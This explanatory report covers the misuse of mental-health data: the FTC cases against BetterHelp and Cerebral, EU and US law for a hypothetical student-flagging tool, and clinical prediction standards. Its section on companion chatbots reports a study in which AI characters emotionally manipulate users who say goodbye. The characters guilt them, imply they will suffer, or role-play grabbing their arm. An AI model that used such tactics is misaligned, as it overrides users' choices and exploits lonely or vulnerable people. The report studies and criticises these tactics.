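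People kept using Crisis Text Line after the Loris scandal. Trujillo puts the total at nearly 10 million conversations, up from 6.7 million in early 2022. But most texters had probably never heard of Loris, and we can't tell from the total whether those who knew about it wrote less openly.

A service could keep answers honest by not telling people about the flag, as the Stockholm clinic did in its trials, but people who later found out might stop trusting it. Knorr and Ammerman's participants instead wanted more information about which answers would lead to a call, and some wanted to opt out of the calls. These changes would probably make more people answer honestly, but the opt-out would also let some people in danger refuse contact.

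Researchers who only want to build or test a model can avoid collecting names. *The Airman's Edge Project*, a suicide-prevention study in the US Air Force, used codes that participants generated from their answers to a few personal questions. In earlier research, such codes matched up to 92.7% of people's answers from one survey to the next. But a service can't use these codes to contact people, so if it wants to offer them help, it still has to ask who they are.

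## BetterHelp and Cerebral: using intake answers to find new customers

BetterHelp, an American company that sells online therapy, used visitors' intake answers to choose who would see its adverts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, acted against BetterHelp in 2023 and against Cerebral, another online mental-health company, in 2024. Both companies settled without a trial and without admitting the allegations, so most of what follows is the FTC's account.

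These companies wanted to predict who would sign up. A false positive is a person who sees the adverts because the system predicted they would sign up, but who never does.

### What BetterHelp asked and promised

Anyone who wanted therapy from BetterHelp first had to fill in a questionnaire. According to the FTC's complaint, which appears in Clym's *FTC Settles Charges For Use Of Sensitive Data For Advertising*, the questions covered depression, thoughts of being better off dead, medication, problems with intimacy and previous therapy. BetterHelp also ran sites for Christians (Faithful Counseling), LGBTQ people (Pride Counseling) and teenagers (Teen Counseling). Teenagers answered the questions before the company asked for their parents' consent. Customers paid $60 to $90 a week.

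From 2017 to 2020, BetterHelp told people who reached the questionnaire's medication question that anything they entered would "stay private between you and your counselor". In December 2020 it narrowed the promise from all the information in the questionnaire to "this information", and a month later to "your health information". It dropped the sentence in October 2021. On the three specialised sites, it told people it would never share their email addresses with anyone. Its pages also carried a seal suggesting that it complied with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, although no government agency or other outside body had checked whether it did.

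### From an intake answer to an advert

BetterHelp advertised through Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. On Facebook, the process worked like this:

1. A visitor answers a question or creates an account. A pixel, which is a small piece of code on the page, records this as an "Event" and sends it to Facebook along with the visitor's email address, IP address or another identifier.
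2. BetterHelp also uploads lists of email addresses. It first hashes them, which turns each address into a string of letters and numbers.
3. Facebook matches the identifiers to its members' accounts. Hashing does not prevent this, because the same address always produces the same string, so Facebook can hash its own members' addresses and compare.
4. BetterHelp chooses a group to copy, such as people who have paid for therapy, and Facebook looks for characteristics and interests that they share.
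5. Facebook shows BetterHelp's adverts to other members who have similar characteristics. WSGR Data Advisor's *FTC Announces Settlement with BetterHelp for Disclosing Consumers' Health Information* (2023) calls such groups "lookalike audiences".
6. Some of these people sign up, the pixel reports it, and Facebook uses their characteristics to choose who sees the next adverts.

BetterHelp collected email addresses only from people looking for therapy, so an address alone revealed something about a person's health. The intake answers revealed more, though BetterHelp sent them to Facebook under neutral names. A "yes" to the question about previous therapy, for example, became "AddToWishlist". But in July 2018 a junior marketing analyst told a Facebook employee what that name meant. The analyst was a recent graduate who had never worked in marketing, and BetterHelp had let the analyst decide whose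 information to upload.

The table lists some of the information BetterHelp used to advertise on Facebook.

| Information | People | Period | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | Over 7 million, of whom Facebook matched over 4 million | 2017–2018 | Advertising to them and to similar people |
| Had been in therapy before | Over 1.5 million | 2018–2020 | Advertising to them again and improving the targeting |
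| "Good" or "fair" finances | Over 3.5 million | 2018–2020 | Finding similar people |
| Said their LGBTQ identity contributed to their mental-health problems | About 600,000 | 2017–2020 | Finding similar people |
| Had become paying customers | Over 180,000 | 2020 | Finding similar people |

BetterHelp also gave Snapchat the email and IP addresses of about 5.6 million visitors. Facebook's terms let it use the information it received for its own research and products, and the FTC says it did so.

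### Predicting who will buy therapy

Building a lookalike audience is a form of engagement prediction, like EngageTriBoost. But the eBridge students had filled in a questionnaire and joined a study. People in a lookalike audience may never have heard of BetterHelp, and they don't know that a computer picked them because they resemble people in therapy.

Lookalike advertising targets people who resemble those who were worried enough to look for a therapist, so the people it targets are also likely to be vulnerable.

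Showing someone an advert costs so little that a company can accept many false positives. Suppose an advert costs 50 cents per person, and a new customer brings in $250 after the company has paid the therapist. By the formula F / (F + M), it is worth advertising to anyone with more than a 1-in-500 chance of signing up. If people in the audience have a 1-in-100 chance, 99% of the flags are wrong, but the company still earns $250 for every $50 it spends.

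BetterHelp's figures suggest that its advertising paid off quickly. It spent $10 million to $20 million on Facebook adverts in 2020, and by 2021 they were bringing in 30,000 to 40,000 new customers a quarter. If spending stayed the same, each new customer cost about $60 to $170. That is less than three weeks' fees, although BetterHelp also had to pay its therapists.

### When the correct prediction does the harm

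In the other cases, the people who lost most from a flag were often those the model had got wrong, such as patients who arrived to find their slot double-booked. Someone wrongly flagged as a likely customer usually just scrolls past the advert.

When a system correctly predicts that someone will pay for therapy, the resulting advert may reach them when they are in no state to compare services or read the terms. They may get good help, but if the service is poor or hard to cancel, they lose money and perhaps the will to try again.

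A correct guess can also reveal a secret. Suppose a student who has told nobody that he is gay shares a tablet with his parents, and an advert for Pride Counseling appears on it. If the guess is wrong, he may have an awkward conversation. If it is right, his parents may learn something he was not ready to tell them. (European law bans some AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, which comes up in the next section.)

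The FTC argues that sharing the data could stigmatize and distress BetterHelp's visitors and customers and affect their jobs, housing or insurance, but its complaint does not describe anyone who lost a job or insurance this way.

People with less money are probably overrepresented among the false negatives. BetterHelp looked for people who resembled visitors with "good" or "fair" finances, so poorer people were presumably less likely to see the adverts, however much they needed help.

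### The settlement with BetterHelp

BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, which the FTC said would go towards partial refunds for people who signed up and paid between August 2017 and December 2020. That is about eight days of the company's 2020 revenue of $345 million. An equal split among the roughly 917,000 paying US customers BetterHelp added between 2018 and 2020 would give each about $8.50, roughly the price of a day's counselling.

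The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans BetterHelp from disclosing information about people's treatment to third parties for advertising, even with their consent. This information includes their questionnaire answers, the fact that they have an account, and anything inferred from either, so the ban would cover a score predicting who will pay. For other disclosures to third parties, BetterHelp must get clear consent separately from its privacy policy, and closing a banner does not count as consent.

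The order restricts disclosure, so BetterHelp could apparently still build its own model from intake answers and use it to decide which past visitors to email, as long as it did not mislead them about this. BetterHelp must also tell the companies that received the data to delete it, and it can't advertise through any of them until that company confirms receiving the instruction. But the order does not bind Facebook, and deleting the data leaves the same gap as it did with Loris's models.

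In its response, BetterHelp says it used "limited, encrypted information" in an "industry-standard practice", and that settling was not an admission of wrongdoing. It says it has never shared members' names or clinical data from therapy sessions with advertisers, or received payment for members' information. All of this could be true without contradicting the FTC's main allegations, which concern email addresses and questionnaire answers rather than therapy sessions. "Encrypted" presumably refers to the hashing, which did not stop Facebook from identifying people.

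The practice was common. Nixon Peabody's *FTC enters the conversation regarding consent for tracking technologies* (2026) cites a 2022 investigation by The Markup and STAT, which found that 49 of 50 telehealth sites shared health data with advertisers. But people filling in BetterHelp's questionnaire had no reason to know this, and BetterHelp had told them it would not share their health data with advertisers.

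### Cerebral

Cerebral sold subscriptions for online treatment, including medication, for conditions such as depression and anxiety. The FTC says it gave information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through tracking tools on its website and apps. The information included names, birth dates, medical and prescription histories, and insurance details. Cerebral gave a similar count in 2023, when it told the US health department that a breach had affected more than 3.1 million people, according to HealthITSecurity.

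The Markup's *Cerebral to Pay $7 Million Fine and Limit Health Data Use* (2024) describes how a pixel sent Meta people's answers to Cerebral's onboarding survey, along with details that could identify them. Cerebral used the information much as BetterHelp did, to advertise to existing users again and to reach new people "demographically similar" to them, according to the complaint quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Bans Cerebral From Harnessing Users' Health Data*.

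Cerebral had promised care that was "safe, secure, and discreet". People began the intake assessment by pressing a large "Get started" button. Small print underneath said that doing so meant agreeing to the terms and the privacy policy. The FTC's *The United States' Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2024) points out that the screen linked to these documents but did not describe what Cerebral would do with the data. Cerebral also sent more than 6,000 patients promotional postcards, without envelopes, that appeared to reveal their diagnosis.

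Cerebral agreed to pay nearly $5.1 million in refunds and a $10 million penalty, but the government suspended $8 million of the penalty because the company could not afford it. The refunds are for charges Cerebral made after customers tried to cancel, not for the data sharing.

The FTC's *Joint Stipulation for Order for Permanent Injunction* (2024) bans Cerebral from using or disclosing people's information for advertising, whereas BetterHelp's ban covers only disclosure. Cerebral may still use limited data, such as which general pages someone visited before logging in, to measure how well its adverts work, but not to target people or build profiles of them. It must also delete most data it does not need for treatment, payment or running the service, unless the patient agrees to let it keep the data. Training a model for anything other than treatment does not count as one of these purposes,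 so Cerebral could not keep patients' records just to predict who will buy.

Cerebral neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2024), it referred to "upholding the highest standards of customer service, data protection, and client privacy". The FTC says the practices began under Kyle Robertson, the founder and former chief executive, and continued after he left in 2022. Robertson did not join the settlement, and the FTC lists the case as pending. Cerebral's order was still awaiting court approval when the government added more defendants, according to the Justice Department's *United States Sues Telehealth Providers and Executives*.

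### Does the advertising bring people into care?

The best defence of this advertising is that many people who need therapy never look for it. An advert might prompt someone like the at-risk students in the eBridge trial to start therapy. BetterHelp says its targeting helped it "reach people who may be interested in our services". If the targeting brought in hundreds of thousands of customers, as the FTC says, some of them probably got help they would otherwise have missed. The FTC asserts that the harm outweighed any benefit to consumers, but its complaint has no data on how customers fared.

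Targeting based on intake answers may not add much. Facebook looked for people who resembled those who had already been in therapy and those who could afford to pay, which is an odd way to find untreated people. BetterHelp could also reach people through other channels, including television, podcasts and search engines. After it cut back on sharing health information in December 2020, its revenue still rose from $345 million in 2020 to $720 million in 2021. This doesn't prove the data was useless, because demand for online therapy was growing during the pandemic, many customers from 2020 stayed on, and Facebook may have kept what it had learned.

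An experiment could test whether the adverts bring people into therapy who would not otherwise have gone. The company would randomly choose some members of a lookalike audience to see no adverts, then ask everyone six months later whether they had started any kind of therapy. Suppose each group has 100,000 people, and 3,200 start therapy in the group that sees adverts, compared with 3,000 in the other group. If 500 people in the first group signed up with the company, it would count all of them as successes, but the adverts would have brought only about 200 people into care. The other 300 would have found help anyway. Even with groups this large, chance variation means the true gain could be anywhere from about 50 to 350 people.

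The experiment should also include a third group whose adverts did not depend on anyone's intake answers. If just as many people in that group started therapy, nothing would justify sharing the answers. The experiment would also need to check whether the new patients had been in therapy before and whether they got better. BetterHelp could answer the first question from its own records, since it already asks everyone about previous therapy.

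### Newer cases

In July 2026 the FTC, Utah and California sued Hims & Hers, a company that sells prescription treatments online. Most of its business is not mental health, but Morgan Lewis' *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks for Digital Health* (2026) lists mental-health treatments among its products. The FTC alleges that the company gave Meta and Snap lists of certain customers and used trackers that reported visitors' actions as "Events". Details of the lists are redacted, but according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, they almost certainly describe the same kind of upload that BetterHelp made. The company calls the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). Five more states joined the suit in November (FTC, 2026), and the court has not yet decided the case.

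Two general telehealth services have settled privacy lawsuits brought by patients. *MDLIVE Privacy Settlement* (Levine, 2026) describes a $3.5 million settlement over alleged Google and Meta tracking on MDLIVE's patient portal, with payments of up to $15 per person. *LiveHealth Online Privacy Settlement* (Levine, 2026) describes a settlement of about $2 million over an appointment-booking tool, with payments estimated at $51 to $102. The MDLIVE settlement covers people who used the portal between May 2023 and August 2025, and the LiveHealth Online settlement covers October 2024 to August 2025, so most or all of each period came after the BetterHelp order.

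### Customers who try to leave

A subscription company also has a reason to keep customers who are about to leave. Cerebral told people they could "cancel anytime", but the FTC says cancelling took several steps and often days, during which the company kept charging them. Cerebral introduced an easier cancellation button in April 2020. Cancellations rose, and Robertson had the button removed after two weeks.

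Hims & Hers allegedly put its cancellation button behind an option to add or remove items from an order. The FTC does not allege that either company predicted who would cancel. Neither needed to, because such obstacles affect only people who try to leave. In a company's records, someone who gives up on cancelling looks the same as someone who is happy to stay, so a model trained on those records would learn to predict who puts up with the obstacles.

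### How companion chatbots answer a goodbye

Companion apps, where people chat with an AI character as they would with a friend or partner, can use the conversation itself to make leaving harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. Most of the apps earn money from subscriptions, adverts or in-app purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer.

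The researchers ran 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. A language model, GPT-4o, simulated the user. It exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
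| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the chatbot would suffer or, in role-play, grabbing the user's arm. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellbeing app, and including it lowers the share to 31%. The abstract describes the goodbyes as real, but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, so the figures show how the apps reply, not how often real users see such replies. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without these tactics, but one app is not enough to tell whether its focus on wellbeing is the reason.

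The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They paid 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies, chosen at random, and could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that the chatbot has something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
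| Physically stopping the user from leaving | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Implying that the chatbot will suffer | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the polite farewell did. Statistical tests suggested that people stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the tactics, and 75% of those people had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, as if they might hurt the chatbot's feelings.

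The extra time was short, and the participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have minded staying. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for months might find it harder to leave, or might be used to the tactics. Another experiment found that the tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers in return for slightly longer conversations.

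De Freitas and colleagues studied how apps respond when users say they are leaving. An app doesn't have to predict these departures, so it almost never gets them wrong. But only about 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records included a goodbye. To keep users who leave without saying so, an app would have to predict when they were about to go, as the dropout models in Saskatchewan and Stockholm tried to do weeks ahead. The study did not test such a system. It would use the same kind of flag that prompts a phone call from a therapist, but to keep people talking when they want to stop.

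### Who turns to AI for support

Students with the lowest wellbeing may be the most exposed to such tactics. *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (University of Bath, 2026) reports a survey of 2,020 of the university's students. One in four had used generative AI for mental-health support in the previous six months, either for advice when distressed, to understand their mental health, or as a personal therapist or coach. More than a third of students with very low wellbeing had done so, and students with a declared disability were also more likely to.

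Only 9.1% of the students invited took part, so the true share could be quite different. Students who use AI for support may have been more likely to respond, while those doing worst may not have responded. The survey also covered one university and included general tools such as ChatGPT, which De Freitas and colleagues excluded from their study. It therefore doesn't show how many students use companion apps or encounter these tactics.

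## How European and US law would treat a tool that flags students

The FTC's cases against BetterHelp and Cerebral were largely about broken promises. A university that sells nothing and breaks no promises must still follow privacy law and, in the EU, the AI Act.

A hypothetical university asks its students every autumn to fill in a questionnaire about mood, sleep and drinking. A model trained on earlier students' answers and counselling records flags students it predicts would not attend counselling if offered it. The university passes the flags to its counselling service, whose software automatically emails each flagged student an extra invitation. A false positive is a flagged student who would have attended anyway and so receives one unnecessary email.

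### Health data and consent in Europe

If the university is in an EU country, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans it from using information about a person's health unless a listed exception applies. Answers about mood and drinking count as health information. The flag probably does too, because it comes from those answers and concerns the use of healthcare.

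The best-known exception is explicit consent, which means the student clearly agrees to this particular use after the university has explained it. A student who fills in a questionnaire to get help has not agreed to a prediction. Students must be able to refuse without losing anything, and to withdraw consent later. The regulation's preamble warns against relying on consent where one side has much more power, as a public authority does over a citizen. A student filling in an enrolment form may feel similar pressure to agree.

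Refusals would also leave gaps, as they did at Northumbria, so the university might prefer an exception that does not depend on consent. One such exception covers healthcare provided under the responsibility of a professional bound by confidentiality. The ICO, which applies Britain's version of the regulation, doubted that this exception would fit early-alert systems. It is unsettled whether the exception could cover them in an EU country, and the answer may differ by country because national laws can add conditions.

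The university would also need a data protection impact assessment because it would be using health data on a large scale. Jisc's code recommends one too. The assessment has to explain why the scoring is necessary, which could be difficult if the university could send every student the same invitation at almost no cost.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but a prediction that turns out wrong does not automatically break this rule. The ICO advises organisations to record a prediction as an estimate. Recording that a student has a 70% chance of not attending can be accurate even if the student attends, while recording that the student "will not engage" would then be inaccurate.

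### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Usually the computer produces only a score, and someone else acts on it. In a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, largely rejected the argument that Article 22 therefore doesn't apply.

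In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after receiving information from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the credit score. SCHUFA gave a general outline but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

According to the law firm Michalsons, the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, explains that this conclusion relied on a report from the German court that referred the case, which said that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

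The court also worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the bank would owe the applicant an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's warning that companies could use this gap to get around Article 22. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

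The invented tool probably falls outside Article 22 for a different reason. It works without human involvement, but an extra email has no significant effect on the student. Article 22 would matter much more if the flag affected who got an appointment.

### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act covers systems that infer from data how to produce their results. The invented tool learned from earlier students, so it almost certainly qualifies. Northumbria's rule of emailing everyone who scored below 50 on a questionnaire probably does not, because people wrote the rule. Simple statistical models like the ones in Saskatchewan are harder to classify. The GDPR applies to all of these tools.

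The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, two of which could concern a tool like this. One is exploiting vulnerabilities due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is likely to. An invitation to free counselling does not do this.

BetterHelp's adverts, or a companion app that makes a lonely user feel guilty for leaving, come closer to what the ban covers. But the ban does not list loneliness as a vulnerability, and an advert that someone can scroll past may not distort their behaviour enough. Someone whose depression amounts to a disability would have a stronger claim. It is unsettled how far the ban applies to this kind of marketing.

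The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in universities and other educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The invented tool predicts attendance, but a university could easily use the same questionnaire to predict sadness. This rule would probably allow that too, because questionnaire answers are not biometric data (measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice). The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data. The ban does not repeat this limit, but the Commission's guidelines on banned practices apply it there too.

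The way a student fills in the questionnaire might count as biometric data. Typing rhythm can, and the Stockholm clinic's newer tool records how many milliseconds patients take to answer. A university that used such timings, or webcam footage, to infer students' moods could break the EU's ban on inferring emotions in education. Concern for students' wellbeing would not be enough to qualify for the medical exception, which the European Commission reads narrowly.

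### Is the tool high-risk?

The EU's AI Act allows "high-risk" systems but imposes extra duties on those who build and use them. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply both tests. Companies and courts do not have to follow the guidelines. According to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, a final version was expected by the end of 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December.

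The Act lists four high-risk purposes in education: deciding who gets a place, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education suits them, and detecting cheating in tests. The invented tool does none of these. The Commission also gives learning-analytics platforms, which track students' engagement and report it to teachers, as an example of a system outside the list. The tool could count as high-risk if a university used wellbeing scores to decide whether a student could return from medical leave, the central issue in the Yale case, because that would be close to deciding who gets a place.

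The list also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential public services, including healthcare. According to the draft, a system that only identifies people who need preventive care is outside the list, as long as its results aren't used to prioritise or exclude people. A tool used to send students an extra invitation to counselling fits that description reasonably well.

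The draft treats a system that sends invitations to breast screening as high-risk if it also checks whether each person is eligible. The university's software might likewise become high-risk if it checked whether flagged students were entitled to counselling before emailing them, although the check would probably affect students less than the prediction does.

Profiling people does not by itself put a system on the high-risk list. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or behaviour, so the invented tool does it. Some systems on the list can be exempt from the extra duties if they do only a minor job, such as sorting documents by type, but a listed system that profiles people cannot use this exemption.

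Whether a tool counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for. Software for predicting or diagnosing an illness usually does, and if it guides treatment decisions, an outside body normally has to assess it before it goes on sale. Such a device would be high-risk under the AI Act. A tool that predicts whether students will attend counselling probably is not a medical device, but one that predicts depression from the same answers probably is. A tool that predicts "low wellbeing", as Northumbria's did, is harder to classify.

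### Which duties apply now

Most of the AI Act's rules already apply, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, shortly before they would have begun. The table uses the dates in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Start date | What applies | The invented tool |
|---|---|---|
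| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans; support for staff's understanding of AI | Has to comply now |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and powers to enforce them | Has to comply now, where a rule is relevant |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems with a high-risk purpose | Affected if it decides who gets appointments |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products | Affected if it is a medical device |

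One reason for the delay is that the technical standards for high-risk systems are late, with only one ready by October 2026. Enforcement of the rules that already apply may also be slow, because each country first has to set up an authority to do it (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

If the tool became high-risk, the university would eventually have to tell students it was using the tool, appoint trained staff to oversee it and, if the university was a public body, assess the effect on students' rights. Because the university built the tool, it would also have to test the tool's accuracy and document the results. A tool already in use before the deadline can be exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, although the Act's original text requires systems for public authorities to comply by August 2030.

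The delay does not affect the GDPR, so a student who objects to the tool today would find the GDPR more useful than the AI Act.

### If the flag rations appointments

Suppose 300 students ask for counselling and the service has room for 200 this term. The software puts the 100 students it rates least likely to attend at the back of the queue. If half of these flags are wrong, as they were when EngageTriBoost predicted log-ins, 50 students who would have attended must wait until next term.

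This probably makes the flag an automated decision under Article 22. Guidelines endorsed by European data-protection regulators give decisions about access to health services as an example of a significant effect. The university would then need either explicit consent or a specific law that serves a substantial public interest, because Article 22 does not accept the healthcare exception for decisions based on health data. Students would also have the right to human review, to give their side and to contest the decision.

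The tool might become high-risk under the AI Act too. The closest example in the Commission's draft is a system that local authorities use to share out limited hours of home care, which the draft classes as high-risk. A state university may count as a public authority, depending on how its country set it up, but student counselling may be too informal to count as an essential service. If the tool is on the list of high-risk uses, it can't qualify for the exemption because it profiles students.

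A private university that rationed appointments in the same way would probably be outside this part of the list, unless it was acting for a public authority. Its students would still lose their places in the queue, but only the GDPR would protect them.

The Act does not treat every system that affects appointments as high-risk. The draft excludes systems for scheduling medical appointments from a separate entry on emergency services. It leaves unclear whether a public hospital that double-books likely no-shows is deciding who gets healthcare. The emergency entry does cover a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental-health service. A queue algorithm like Crisis Text Line's could therefore be high-risk in Europe if the country counted the helpline as an emergency service.

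### If a counsellor decides

If the software instead only recommends who should wait and a counsellor makes the final choice, it is still high-risk under the AI Act. The Commission's draft classifies systems by their purpose, whether or not a person makes the final decision.

Having a counsellor review the flags can make a large difference under the GDPR, because Article 22 applies only to decisions that a computer makes on its own. But the counsellor has to do more than approve the list. A counsellor who reads a student's answers, talks to the student and is free to overrule the flag is making a real decision, while one who has ten minutes to review 100 names probably isn't.

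Under the SCHUFA ruling, how often people follow the score seems to matter. If the counsellor moves 97 of 100 flagged students to the back of the queue, the score leads to the same result "in almost all cases", and the university would struggle to argue that the counsellor decided. That argument would be much stronger if the counsellor overruled 40 of the flags. The court did not set a percentage, so the cases in between are unsettled.

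When half the flags are wrong, a counsellor who agrees with nearly all of them is either not checking or cannot tell which ones are wrong, and in both cases the review does little for the students. A high rate of agreement alone does not prove that nobody is checking, since a careful counsellor would also agree with an accurate score.

### If a private app runs the tool

If a company runs the questionnaire in its own app and sends the flags to the university's counselling service, the situation is closer to the SCHUFA case, with the company in SCHUFA's position and the service in the bank's. If the service almost always follows the flags when it rations appointments, the company may itself be making automated decisions, in which case it would owe students an explanation of how it scored them.

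The ruling concerned credit agencies and contracts, and the CJEU might not extend it to counselling. But its reasoning fits, because the counsellors may not know how the app calculates its flags.

Under the AI Act, a company that a public university hires to help allocate appointments falls under the same entry as the university, because it acts on the university's behalf. A company that sells counselling directly to students does not fall under that entry, but its app could still be a medical device.

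EU lawmakers are also considering changes to the GDPR. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus* describes a proposal that would let companies automate any decision needed for a contract, even if a person could have made it. That could help an app whose users pay for a subscription. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights group EDRi, reported that the Council, which represents national governments, seemed to have dropped the change. The Council published its own amendments in June, but this part of the reform was moving more slowly than the AI part, according to EACCNY (2026), a transatlantic business group. Unless lawmakers also changed the rule on health data, an app that scored wellbeing answers would still need explicit consent for automated decisions with significant effects.

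### The same tool in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. If the university were in Seattle, which privacy law applied would depend mostly on who held the record and why.

FERPA (the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act) covers student records at institutions that receive federal education funding, which includes nearly all universities. HIPAA, the health-privacy law, covers health insurers, healthcare providers that bill electronically, and companies that handle data for them. It excludes records that fall under FERPA, so it often doesn't apply to a campus counselling centre's records on student clients.

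| Who holds the answers and flags | Law that probably applies |
|---|---|
| The university's wellbeing office | FERPA |
| A campus counsellor, only to treat the student | Neither HIPAA nor most of FERPA; state law on medical records |
| An outside clinic that bills insurers electronically | HIPAA |
| An app that works for the university under its control | FERPA |
| An app that the student finds and downloads | Usually neither; consumer-protection law and some state health-data laws |

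The second row is there because FERPA has an exception for treatment records, which a counsellor or doctor makes and uses only to treat a student. The questionnaire would not qualify, since the university gives it to all students and most are not in treatment. The invented university also trained its model on old counselling records. Training a model is not treatment, so those records may no longer fall under the exception. This point is unsettled, and the law was not written with such models in mind.

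FERPA gives students the right to see their education records, which would include the flag. They can also ask the university to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading. A student could use this right to fix a wrong date of birth, but it is unclear whether it would cover a wrong prediction. FERPA does not generally let students challenge a judgment such as a grade, and a university could argue that a prediction is also a judgment.

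FERPA allows the university to share the flag, without asking the student, with staff who have a legitimate educational reason to see it. The university may also choose to tell the student's parents if they claim the student as a dependant for tax purposes. At least one eBridge student did not want their parents to know. Students cannot sue under FERPA and can only complain to the US Department of Education.

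FERPA mainly controls who sees a record and has no rule against automated decisions, so rationing appointments or adding a counsellor to make the final decision would change little under it. A student who lost an appointment because of symptoms of depression would have a better chance under disability-discrimination law, which the Yale students relied on.

HIPAA would not stop an outside clinic from using predictions to ration care. The clinic can generally use its patients' records to run its own services without their permission, and predicting no-shows is probably part of that. It would need a patient's written permission to use the records for most marketing.

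### Washington State's health-data law

Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to protect health information that HIPAA does not cover. The act applies to companies and non-profit organisations of any size, and it covers information they infer about someone's health, including by machine learning. It would almost certainly cover a flag that an app calculates from a user's answers to wellbeing questions.

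The law would probably not cover the invented university. It does not apply to government agencies, which should exclude a state university and the companies that process data for it. A private university is not a government agency, but the law also exempts information that FERPA governs.

When students download an app themselves, the company needs their consent to collect health data for anything beyond the service they asked for. Under this law, "collecting" includes inferring, so the company can store a student's mood diary entries without separate consent, but it probably needs consent to predict whether the student will start therapy. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The company needs a separate consent to share the prediction with anyone else, and a signed authorisation to sell it.

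An app that the university pays for but does not control is the hardest case. If students give their answers directly to the company, and the company decides how to use them, the answers may never become university records. Washington's law would then apply instead of FERPA. Most students could not tell which law covered them, because the app would look the same either way.

Unlike FERPA, Washington's law lets people sue. They can also demand that a company delete their health data, and the company must pass the request on to everyone it shared the data with, who must delete it too. The law does not specify whether a company must also retrain a model trained on the deleted data.

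## Clinical-prediction standards applied to the eBridge model

A tool that flags students can be lawful and still make poor predictions. Medical researchers have written several standards for prediction models. TRIPOD+AI covers the paper that describes a model, PROBAST+AI helps readers judge how far to trust that paper, and DECIDE-AI covers the first small-scale use on real patients. These standards were designed mainly for health outcomes such as heart attacks, but most of the same questions apply to predicting whether a student will log in to a counselling site.

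### The three standards

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items, divided into 52 subitems, that researchers should report about a prediction model. They include who will use the model and at what point in a person's care, how the researchers chose any threshold, and how well the model performs in different social groups. The team surveyed researchers, clinicians, journal editors and others twice, with 200 people answering the second survey, and then settled the list at a meeting. An item on involving patients in the research got 69% support, one point below the cut-off, but the organisers still put it to the meeting, and it is in the final version. TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a study can report every item even if its model is useless.

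*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it, grouped into four domains: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Readers rate each domain for risk of bias, a systematic error that makes a model look better or worse than it is. One domain at high risk puts the whole evaluation at high risk (*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*). Few models do well on these ratings. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a review of models that search people's posts for warning signs, rated at least five of them at high risk, all partly because of how researchers chose the participants.

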